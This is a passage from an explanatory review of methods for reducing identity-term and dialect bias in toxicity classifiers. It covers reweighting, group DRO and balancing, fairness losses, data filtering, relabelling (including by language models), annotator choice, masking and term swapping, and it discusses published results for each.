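1. Estimate P(y | z) by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the identity terms alone (on the two comment datasets, from the terms and the text's length). Split the data into parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that a text's own label plays no part in its estimate of P(y | z).
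2. Set Q(y) to the share of each label in the whole dataset and calculate w for every text.
3. Train and validate the real classifier with the weighted loss.

This example uses "gay" again and ignores length and other terms. Of the 868 comments with the word, 57.4% are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. A toxic comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574, or about 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426, or about 2.12. The 498 toxic comments now count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785. The total is still 868, and the weighted toxic share is 9.6%.

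Weighting here puts more emphasis on the 370 harmless uses of "gay" already in the training data and removes five sixths of the toxic comments' influence. Unlike adding text, it gives the classifier no new examples of harmless uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and compared it with adding examples. For the Wikipedia comments, they quote Dixon and colleagues' results. For Civil Comments, they added 15,249 texts from the Wikipedia data. For a set of 12,097 tweets labelled sexist or normal, they added copies of tweets with the gendered words swapped.

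| Data | Training | AUC, real texts | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | Standard | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | Swapped copies | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| | Weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia | Standard | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | Added texts | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | Weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
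| Civil Comments | Standard | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | Added texts | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | Weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

Weighting reduced both kinds of gap on all three datasets, though the fall in FNED on Civil Comments could be due to chance. It also lowered AUC on real texts, by 0.004 for Wikipedia, 0.006 for Civil Comments and 0.023 for the tweets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on the tweets to the removal of the biased pattern, which still helps classification on a test set with the same skew as the training data. Adding texts did nearly as well on Civil Comments without lowering AUC, so weighting is mainly attractive when suitable texts are hard to find.

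The drop in FPED on Civil Comments overstates the improvement. The weighted classifier flagged only 0.1% of the harmless template sentences, down from 3.5%, and with so few false positives, the rates for different terms can hardly differ. Its FNR also fell, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so it wasn't just flagging fewer sentences of every kind. But FPED and FNED are calculated only from template sentences, which are easier to classify than real comments.

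### Whether the ideal world is the right target

Assumption 2 is the contentious one. Under it, the excess of toxic comments about gay people is an artefact of how the dataset was made, but part of that excess may be real. Borkan's raters marked as toxic 28.4% of the Civil Comments that mention homosexual people, twice the share for comments that mention women. Some of that difference may come from the raters, but it would be surprising if none of it reflected real hostility.

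The weights multiply the odds of toxicity for every comment containing "gay" by 0.17 / 2.12, or about 0.08. If a comment's wording makes it 90% likely to be toxic in the original data, its odds are 9 to 1. A classifier that fits the weighted data perfectly gives it odds of about 0.7 to 1, a score of about 0.4, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 leaves it up. This has the same effect as raising the threshold for comments with this word from 0.5 to 0.93. The change corrects a mistake if the excess toxicity among these comments is an artefact, but if the excess is real, the site will miss more attacks on gay people than it needs to.

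Assumption 3 fails for datasets collected by keyword, such as Davidson's, because the tweets were selected by their wording. Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged. If annotators marked a harmless AAE tweet as abusive, a lower weight reduces the influence of that mistake, but also that of every correctly labelled abusive tweet in the dialect.

A more modest case for the method doesn't depend on an ideal world. In the weighted data, an identity term on its own carries no information about the label, so a classifier gains nothing by relying on the term alone and has to use the rest of the sentence. That seems a good enough reason to use the weights, but it doesn't make the resulting scores correct for a platform where base rates differ.

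### Weighting by phrases instead of groups

Zhang and colleagues' method requires a list of identity terms, which doesn't help with dialect. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, borrowed a method from fact-checking research that needs neither a list of terms nor group labels. It finds two-word phrases that occur mostly under one label and gives more weight to examples where those phrases occur under a different label.

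Each tweet i gets an extra weight αᵢ, so that it counts 1 + αᵢ times. For each phrase j and label c, the bias is the weighted share of tweets with the phrase that have that label:

b(j, c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over tweets with phrase j and label c / Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all tweets with phrase j.

If a phrase occurs in ten tweets and nine of them are labelled offensive, its bias towards "offensive" is 0.9. Giving the tenth tweet an α of 8 brings the bias down to 0.5. Since a tweet contains many phrases, an optimiser looks for the set of weights that minimises

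Σ over phrases of (the highest b(j, c) of any label) + λ‖α‖,

where the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT with each tweet's loss multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

They tested the classifiers on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in white-aligned language, chosen with the usual dialect detector. The table shows how many times higher the average predicted probability of each label was for the AAE tweets:

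| Training data | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | racism | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | hate | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson | offensive | 2.5 | 1.8 |

For "offensive", the average probability fell from 36% to 19% on the AAE tweets and from 14% to 11% on the white-aligned ones. For "sexism", however, the average on white-aligned tweets rose from 5.5% to 9.2%. The AAE-to-white-aligned ratio of 2.6 implies that the average on AAE tweets rose too, from 16% to about 24%, so the ratio improved even though both averages got worse. The tweets were unlabelled, so the test can't measure how many of the predictions were wrong.

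Performance fell more than with Zhang and colleagues' weights. Macro F1 dropped from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues point out that the test sets have the same links between phrases and labels as the training sets, so a classifier that relies on them less will score lower. But the method also cannot distinguish a phrase that is merely common in a dialect from one that signals abuse. It reduces the influence of both, so some of the drop in F1 probably reflects worse classification.

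### Training for the worst-off group

The weights so far are fixed before training starts. Another family of methods lets them depend on where a classifier does badly.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all texts, so a small group can do very badly without affecting the total much. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

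minimise the maximum over g of (1 / n_g) Σ L(x, y) over the texts in g.

A group g is a combination of identity and label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims, and n_g is its size. The algorithm gives each group a weight and multiplies it by exp(η · L_g) after every batch of examples, where L_g is the group's current loss and η is a small constant. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in training until the classifier improves on them.

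Group DRO requires someone to mark the identities in every training comment. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method, abbreviated JTT, that avoids this:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training texts that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second classifier on a dataset in which each of those texts appears λ times and every other text once.

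The idea is that a briefly trained classifier learns the easy patterns, such as the link between identity terms and toxicity, and fails where they don't hold. On Civil Comments, the group with the lowest accuracy made up 0.9% of the training data but 7.8% of the collected errors, and the errors included 97% of that group. However, if the first classifier judges a mislabeled text correctly, that text also counts as an error, and the second classifier then trains on the wrong label λ times.

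Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether either method was necessary. They compared both with plain balancing, which gives each group the same chance of supplying the next training example, and with discarding texts until all groups are the same size. They divided the training comments into four groups, according to whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity. The groups were very unequal in size. Among comments that mentioned no identity, 148,186 were harmless and only 12,731 were toxic, so balancing makes each of these toxic comments about twelve times as likely to be drawn as each of the harmless ones.

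The table combines the two papers' results on Civil Comments. Both papers measured worst-group accuracy over the sixteen groups that WILDS defines. A dash means that the paper did not report the figure.

| Method | Identities marked in training data | Average accuracy (Liu) | Worst group (Liu) | Worst group (Idrissi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 92.6% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| JTT | no | 91.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
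| Balancing the labels only | no | – | – | 67.5% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Balancing the groups | yes | – | – | 72.0% |
| Discarding texts to balance the groups | yes | – | – | 71.8% |

Plain balancing did at least as well as group DRO, and the differences among the last three rows are within the variation between training runs. Discarding texts was by far the fastest method, taking a median of about 5 minutes per pass through the data across four datasets, compared with 39 for group DRO. But Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO did clearly better on one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

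Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much performance is lost with these methods, because a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 88.7% by Idrissi and colleagues' count, almost the same as group DRO. For this reason, *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) uses accuracy balanced over groups and labels.

The method in the third row of the table ignores identities altogether. Liu and colleagues also note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on Civil Comments. Balancing makes toxic comments, which are 11.3% of the data, count for half, so the classifier should flag more comments of every kind, lowering its FNRs and raising its FPRs. If worst-group accuracy still improves, the worst group under standard training must have consisted of toxic comments that the classifier missed. Much of the gain on this benchmark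 therefore probably comes from catching more attacks, and only the last few points from treating identity terms differently. Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer false flags on harmless comments about gay people.

All of these methods still need some group labels. Researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training, and both papers did so by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with the identities marked. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, with JTT losing 20.

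When to stop training matters because a large model can eventually fit every training example, whatever its weight, after which the weights have little effect. Worst-group accuracy under balancing and group DRO peaked early and then declined. Discarding texts held up better, since a model can't memorise examples that have been removed.

### What reweighting does to the scores

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares three ways of training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments: standard training, weighting each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its combination of identity and label, and group DRO. The paper also reports the expected calibration error, which groups texts by score and averages the difference between the scores and the actual share of toxic texts in each group.

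| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Extra calibration error, white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9, white | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
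| Harmless comments scored above 0.9, Muslim | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

"Extra" means in excess of the error on comments that mention no identity.

Both methods raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities, so harmless comments about a group less often outscored toxic background comments. Both also lowered the BNSP AUC wherever there were enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about a group more often scored below harmless background comments. The subgroup AUC stayed the same, so the classifiers became no better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same group. The methods mostly moved comments about each group down the ranking relative to other comments, much as expected from the calculation for "gay".

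Reweighting roughly tripled the extra calibration error for comments mentioning white or Black people. Group DRO removed the differences in calibration between groups, but only by making the scores unreliable for everyone. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off groups is called levelling down.

The last two rows matter most to a site that deletes comments automatically. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.21 to 0.13, but a site with a threshold of 0.9 would have deleted one in ten of them instead of one in two hundred. At a threshold of 0.5, the results were mixed. Comments mentioning Black people had an error rate 16.7 points above the background under standard training, 22.8 points with reweighting and 14.7 with group DRO. For comments mentioning gay or lesbian people, both methods narrowed the difference. The test set has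 only 146 comments mentioning Black people and 129 mentioning gay or lesbian people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the changes in ranking are too consistent to be chance.

The outcome also depends on how researchers define the groups. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentions, while Liu and colleagues considered only whether it mentions any. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested different groupings on four datasets, including Civil Comments. With both group DRO and resampling, some groupings improved worst-group accuracy over standard training and others made it worse.

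### Penalising differences in accuracy

A developer who wants equal results for two groups can also write that aim into the loss. Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed such a loss, Group Accuracy Parity (GAP), in *Fairly Accurate*. The same team published a fuller version as *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025).

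The difficulty is that accuracy is a count of right and wrong verdicts. A tiny change in the model's internal numbers usually changes no verdict, so training gets no hint about which way to go. GAP replaces accuracy with the cross-entropy, a loss that changes smoothly with the scores, and penalises the squared difference between the two groups:

total loss = CE(all texts) + λ · (CE(group 1) − CE(group 0))².

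The group terms weight toxic and harmless texts by the inverse of their frequency, so that the more common label does not dominate. A larger λ puts more emphasis on equality. These are the accuracies with BERT, in per cent. In the Davidson data, the larger group is tweets in standard English and the smaller is tweets in AAE. In Civil Comments, the larger group is comments about women and the smaller is comments about men.

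| Data | Loss | Overall | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Standard | 88.8 | 90.4 | 84.5 | 5.9 |
| | GAP | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | Standard | 84.7 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 3.9 |
| | GAP | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |

GAP almost closed the accuracy gap between the groups, but overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points on one dataset and 0.3 on the other. About half of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the larger group. An alternative loss, which compares the groups separately on toxic and on harmless texts, left gaps of 1.0 and 1.8 points and slightly higher overall accuracy. Gupta and colleagues conclude that GAP did better, but they judged both by the accuracy gap, which GAP targets and the alternative does not.

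Since the right λ is a matter of opinion, the team also trained a second network that produces the classifier's final layer for any balance between accuracy and equality. An operator can then compare the whole range of trade-offs and pick one without retraining for each. Across that range, GAP had the smallest accuracy gaps of the three fairness losses the team tried.

A classifier can be equally accurate across groups and still have different false positive and false negative rates for each. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) uses the same loss to identify which group a post is about. The loss fits that task better because mistaking one group for another is equally bad in either direction. In hate speech detection, the two kinds of error are not equally bad, and the Davidson data illustrates the problems this can cause.

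Annotators labelled 8,725 of the 9,027 AAE tweets in that dataset toxic, which leaves 3.3% harmless. The standard classifier was wrong on 15.5% of AAE tweets. If the test tweets have the same mix, at least 12 of those 15.5 points must be tweets labelled toxic that it failed to flag, even if it wrongly flagged every harmless one. The easiest way to raise accuracy on AAE is therefore to flag more AAE tweets. A classifier that flagged all of them would be 96.7% accurate on AAE, far better than the one trained with GAP.

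That would be an improvement as measured against the labels. But if some of those labels are wrong, as the experiments by Sap and colleagues suggest, the loss rewards the classifier for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Gupta and colleagues say that they balance accuracy on the dataset as annotated and leave bias in the labels to other researchers.

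## Filtering and relabelling when the labels are biased

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, but it keeps the label that the annotators gave. If the labels are biased against a dialect, that is a serious limitation:

1. Annotators marked some harmless AAE tweets as abusive, and they made this mistake less often with other tweets.
2. A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels. Mistakes scattered at random mostly cancel out, but mistakes that go along with a dialect form a pattern, and the classifier picks it up.
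3. The test labels come from the same annotators, so a classifier that repeats their mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them.

The evidence that annotators misjudged AAE comes mainly from Sap and colleagues, whose workers marked fewer AAE tweets as offensive once they knew the likely dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. But nobody knows what share of the labels is wrong.

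Biased test labels can make a biased classifier score better than a correct one. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 AAE tweets are abusive and 700 are harmless, but the annotators also label 100 of the harmless ones as abusive. Measured against these labels, a classifier that reproduces every label has an accuracy of 100% and an FPR of 0%, although it flags 100 of the 700 harmless tweets, or 14%. A classifier that classifies every tweet correctly has an accuracy of only 90% and an FNR of 25%. The measured FPR doesn't show the bias because it is calculated only from tweets labelled harmless, which excludes the 100 mislabelled ones.

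Real test sets can mislead in this way. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled several datasets with the context of each text's author in mind and tested three language models on them. All three were less accurate against the original labels than against the new ones. On hate speech, GPT-4o scored only 46% against the original labels.

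Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared three ways of handling biased data: steering the classifier away from known cues, discarding suspect examples and changing the labels. They trained RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, on the Founta tweets without the spam, which left 32,000 toxic tweets (abusive or hateful) and 54,000 harmless ones.

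### Training beside a biased model

Learned-Mixin, a method from research on other language tasks, trains the classifier together with a much simpler model that sees only the biased features, such as the number of swear words. The method combines the two models' probabilities for each label:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b),

where p comes from the classifier, b comes from the simple model, and g(x) is a learned weight that sets how much the simple model counts for text x. Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction p̂. Afterwards the developer discards the simple model and keeps the classifier.

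Suppose that g(x) is 1 and that the simple model gives any tweet with a swear word a 95% probability of being toxic. If the tweet is labelled toxic, the combined prediction gives the correct label a 95% probability even when the classifier is at 50%, so the classifier learns little from it. If the tweet is labelled harmless, the classifier has to give "harmless" a 95% probability just to bring the combined prediction to 50%. The classifier therefore learns most of what it knows about swear words from tweets that contain them but are labelled harmless. The simple model would have no effect if g(x) shrank to zero, and a penalty on the entropy of its weighted prediction prevents this.

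With swear words as the biased feature, Learned-Mixin cut the FPR on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. Accuracy on all test tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the FPR on tweets with neutral identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. When Zhou and colleagues added the simple model back at test time, accuracy returned to about 94.2%. The classifier had therefore trained properly, and it lost accuracy because it stopped relying on a cue that usually agrees with the label.

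A second version of Learned-Mixin used slurs and identity terms as well as swear words. On tweets with swear words, its FPR was 44.6%, compared with 64.7% for standard training, but its F1 was 90.4, compared with 97.3. Standard training could get those scores only if at most about 250 of the 3,236 test tweets with swear words were harmless. Learned-Mixin therefore wrongly flagged at most 50 fewer harmless tweets than standard training, and it missed roughly 400 more tweets that were labelled toxic. Some of those 400 may be harmless tweets with a wrong label, but they can't be distinguished from real abuse using this test set.

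The evidence on slurs is even weaker. The FPR was 85.7% for standard training and 71.4% for the version that used all the words. The steps between the reported rates, and the F1 scores, suggest that about 14 of the 553 tweets with slurs were harmless, so the improvement amounts to two tweets.

Zhou and colleagues could not build a version for identity terms alone, because a model given only those terms was 63% accurate, too weak to be useful in the combination. They did build one for dialect, in which the simple model used only the dialect detector's estimates. It lowered the FPR on AAE tweets only slightly, from 16.8% to 16.1%.

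### Discarding the easy examples

Filtering is based on the assumption that texts whose labels are very easy to predict are most likely to contain a misleading shortcut. It does not require a list of suspicious features.

AFLite trains many linear classifiers on different parts of the data and tests each on the texts it was not trained on. It discards the texts that most of the classifiers label correctly, then repeats until the dataset reaches the desired size.

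DataMaps instead follows one large model through its training. After each pass through the data, it records the probability the model gives to each text's label in the dataset. Texts with a high average probability are "easy", those with a low average are "hard", and those whose probability varies a lot from pass to pass are "ambiguous". A developer then trains a new classifier on one of these subsets.

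Discarding easy texts is particularly appealing for label bias because it may remove systematic errors, though it may also concentrate random ones. A harmless AAE tweet that annotators wrongly marked as abusive fits the pattern in the rest of the data, so it should be among the easy texts that are discarded. A one-off mistake contradicts that pattern, so it should be among the hard texts that remain.

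Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the training data in each case, with the original proportion of toxic tweets. The last column gives the share of African American authors' tweets that the classifier flagged minus the share for white authors, measured on a separate set of 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training data | Accuracy | FPR, identity terms | FPR, swear words | FPR, AAE | Gap by author's race (points) |
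|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3% | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 7.8 |

Training on the hard subset gave the best results overall. It lowered every FPR without reducing accuracy, even though the subset was only a third of the data. The correlation between AAE and the toxic label was 0.41 in the full data, 0.29 in the hard subset and 0.53 in the easy one, roughly as expected if the systematic errors are easy to predict. But training on the hard subset barely changed the gap between Black and white authors. AFLite narrowed that gap somewhat but did not lower the FPR on AAE.

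The easy subset had a stronger link between identity terms and toxicity than the full data, yet the classifier trained on it had the lowest FPR on tweets with those terms. Its F1 on those tweets was also lower, at 86.8 against 89.8. Zhou and colleagues suspect that errors in the test labels distort the comparison. They cite three test tweets with doubtful labels, including a self-deprecating one that annotators marked as toxic, apparently because of the word "piss". The classifier trained on easy texts gave all three the same labels as the annotators did.

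How well filtering works also depends on how researchers collected the data. The Davidson tweets came from a search for hateful terms, and their easy subset was 99.7% toxic, which made it useless for training.

### Relabelling through a rewording

The remaining option is to correct the labels. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet and the same tweet reworded in white-aligned English deserve the same label. They proceeded in four steps:

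1. Take the 8,260 training tweets in AAE that annotators labelled toxic.
2. Have GPT-3, a language model from 2020, reword each one, after showing it four example pairs.
3. Run the rewording through two classifiers, one trained on the original tweets and the other on the reworded ones.
4. If either classifier judges the rewording harmless, change the original tweet's label to harmless.

"Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!", for example, became "Retweet if you like this!", and so lost its toxic label. In all, 954 labels (12%) changed. The classifier trained on the new labels had the lowest FPR of all the methods on AAE tweets, 12.7%, down from 16.8%. It also had the smallest gap in flagging rates between Black and white authors, 3.7 percentage points, down from 5.4. F1 on the test set dropped from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test set still had the old labels, so part of that drop may be correct predictions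 scored as errors.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. If that rate holds for the rest, about 150 abusive tweets are now labelled harmless, though with a sample of 50, the rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. GPT-3 may also have removed the abuse from some tweets along with the dialect. In one published example, it replaced the n-word with "guy".

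Another problem is that the labels changed only from toxic to non-toxic. A classifier trained on fewer AAE tweets labelled toxic will presumably flag fewer AAE tweets, whether or not the right labels changed. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets would have tested this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. The narrower gap between authors also rests on few tweets. If African Americans' share of the 12,000 tweets matched their share of the survey's participants, only about 22 fewer of their tweets were flagged.

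Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against using its method in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little text in the many varieties of AAE. They recommend that people do the rewording and that AAE speakers or experts do the annotation.

### Labels from members of the group

Recruiting annotators from the affected group might improve the labels. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool from neither group rate the same set of more than 25,000 Civil Comments.

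The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. But the pools disagreed considerably on some comments, in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a group's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed. Every control rater, but no African American rater, judged it toxic to say sarcastically that a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. Every African American rater, but no control rater, found toxicity in a comment that pointedly noted that a killer was black and his victims white.

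Changing the raters therefore changes which comments count as toxic more than how many do. It does not necessarily lower a group's FPR, and it may catch attacks that outsiders miss. However, these comments came from news sites and were about groups, so they are weak evidence about dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of AAE posts, contrary to its authors' expectations. It recommends choosing annotators who speak AAE or know that its typical words are not toxic in themselves, or giving annotators instructions that make this clear. Knowledge of the dialect seems to be a better criterion than race for choosing annotators.

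### Keeping the disagreement

When annotators disagree, datasets usually keep only the majority label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. With soft labels, the classifier learns to predict how the annotators' judgements are split. With perspectivist learning, it predicts each annotator's judgement separately. The 2025 edition of their competition covered tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm, but the 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny.

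If a share q of the annotators call a text hateful, the soft-label loss for a score f is

−[q · log f + (1 − q) · log(1 − f)],

which is smallest when f = q. A text that two out of three annotators call hateful thus has a target of 0.67 instead of 1.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared the approaches on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect had labelled each comment as sexist or not. For two fine-tuned models, macro F1 averaged between 0.751 and 0.755 under every approach, so keeping the annotators' disagreement did not reduce accuracy. Keeping it brought the predictions slightly closer to the distribution of votes, though the change was clear in only a minority of comparisons. Soft labels improved predictions on comments the annotators disagreed about but worsened them on comments they agreed about.

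None of the models reliably identified disputed comments, which an operator might want to send to a human reviewer. The best had an AUC of 0.67 for ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones, less than 0.09 higher than a simple word-count model's.

Soft labels also do not correct a bias that most annotators share. If two out of three annotators mistake a harmless AAE tweet for abuse, its target of 0.67 is still above a threshold of 0.5, and if all three do, the soft label is identical to the hard one. Soft labels can only preserve a correct judgement that at least one annotator made, which is a reason to include annotators who speak the dialect.

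### Relabelling by language model

Language models have since become good enough to label whole datasets. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on human labels for three of the four base models. On one of these, macro F1 rose from 0.726 to 0.771. Both sets of classifiers made about 2.1 false positives for every false negative.

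Errors on particular topics don't show up in the totals. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile at a rate 49 percentage points higher than the human annotators did. With a prompt that asked for a single verdict, it also over-flagged comments about Islam by 21 points. That excess disappeared when the researchers split the task into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. Training on GPT-5.2's labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A site that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes.

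The main objection to automatic relabelling is that it replaces the annotators' bias with the model's. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses GPT-4o to re-annotate the training texts that most influence a classifier's errors, and replaces the human label with GPT-4o's wherever they differ. Whether this improves the labels depends on GPT-4o's own errors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM relabelled an existing dataset, changing 748 labels from non-hateful to hateful and only 270 from hateful to non-hateful.

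Such errors can fall on the groups that relabelling is meant to help. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 60.9% of the non-hateful HateXplain posts about Africans as hate speech, but only 13.8% of those about women. Adding learned decision rules to the prompt cut the model's false positive rate on posts about the eight groups from 40.9% to 16.8% and raised F1 from 72.0 to 77.4. The rate for posts about Africans was still 34.8%, so better instructions greatly reduce the errors but don't remove the difference between groups.

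High agreement between the model and people is not enough to rule this out. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared LLM labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million Civil Comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Yue and Vance also set Haiku and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to flag as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku agreed with the crowd better, but its errors caused more distortion in the relation between toxicity and a comment's position in the thread. "You" is not an identity term, but the same thing could happen with any feature more common in one group's speech. Yue and Vance's remedy is to have people label a random sample, drawn with known probabilities, and use it to correct the statistics. That would be a good way to audit relabelled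 data by dialect, though it doesn't repair the individual labels.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) warns against keeping only the texts on which a classifier and an LLM agree. The two may share a bias, and the filter may remove the difficult cases where human judgement matters most.

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, propose a more cautious method. They put the text and its existing label into the prompt as an example, then ask the LLM to label the same text. The model usually copies the label. If it gives a different one, the method treats the original as an error and replaces it. On two emotion datasets, correcting all the labels raised F1 only slightly, from 0.652 to 0.653 and from 0.689 to 0.692, while using the LLM's unaided labels lowered it to 0.427 and 0.613. Correcting only the training labels lowered F1 to 0.642 and 0.680. This could be because the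 old test labels penalise a better classifier or because the corrections were wrong.

Chochlakis and colleagues also tried the method on sentences with reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, which had one set of labels for speakers inside the community and another for outsiders. The stronger models learned from the examples that insiders' uses were harmless. But the models reproduced the labels for outsiders better than those for insiders, and the researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings.

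## Making the classifier rely less on identity words

A developer can limit the influence of identity terms directly, instead of reweighting or relabelling the training examples. The simplest way is to hide these terms from the classifier.

### Masking the terms

Masking deletes every identity term or replaces it with a placeholder. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested deletion on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,655 posts from a social network popular with the far right. They trained BERT on the posts with and without 25 terms such as "muslim" and "black", then ran both versions on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained those terms and that they assumed were free of hate speech. Deleting the terms cut the share of articles wrongly flagged from 22.2% to 10.2%. But recall on the Gab posts also fell, from 66.8% to 60.1%,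 evidently because the terms help identify real hate speech too.

Masking also affects only the words on the list. Garg and colleagues' placeholder classifier scored "Some people are Muslim" at 0.61 but "Some people are Christian" at 0.16, because "Christian" was not one of its training terms. The rest of a sentence can also reveal the group. After the first word is masked, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ in their last word.

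### Swapping the terms

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps identity words in the training data but weakens their link with the label. For each training text that names a group, the developer adds a copy that names another group and has the same label. If "women" occurs mostly in sexist tweets, "men" will then occur in just as many, so neither word predicts the label better than the other.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried swapping gendered words on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. They measured the gaps on 1,152 template sentences. With a GRU, a type of neural network that reads a text word by word, swapping cut FPED from 0.254 to 0.040 and FNED from 0.301 to 0.044, while AUC on real tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.879. Adding word vectors that other researchers had stripped of gender stereotypes reduced the gaps to 0.027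 and 0.006 and AUC to 0.873. The vectors alone had little effect.

Even so, this classifier had an AUC of only 0.667 on the templates, up from 0.633. It scored a harmless sentence above an offensive one about a third of the time, and had become almost equally bad for both genders. Better data helped more. On the larger Founta dataset, no network had a gap above 0.045, even without correction. When Park and colleagues trained another network on that dataset first and then applied the other two methods, its AUC rose from 0.631 to 0.912 on the templates but fell from 0.890 to 0.855 on real tweets.

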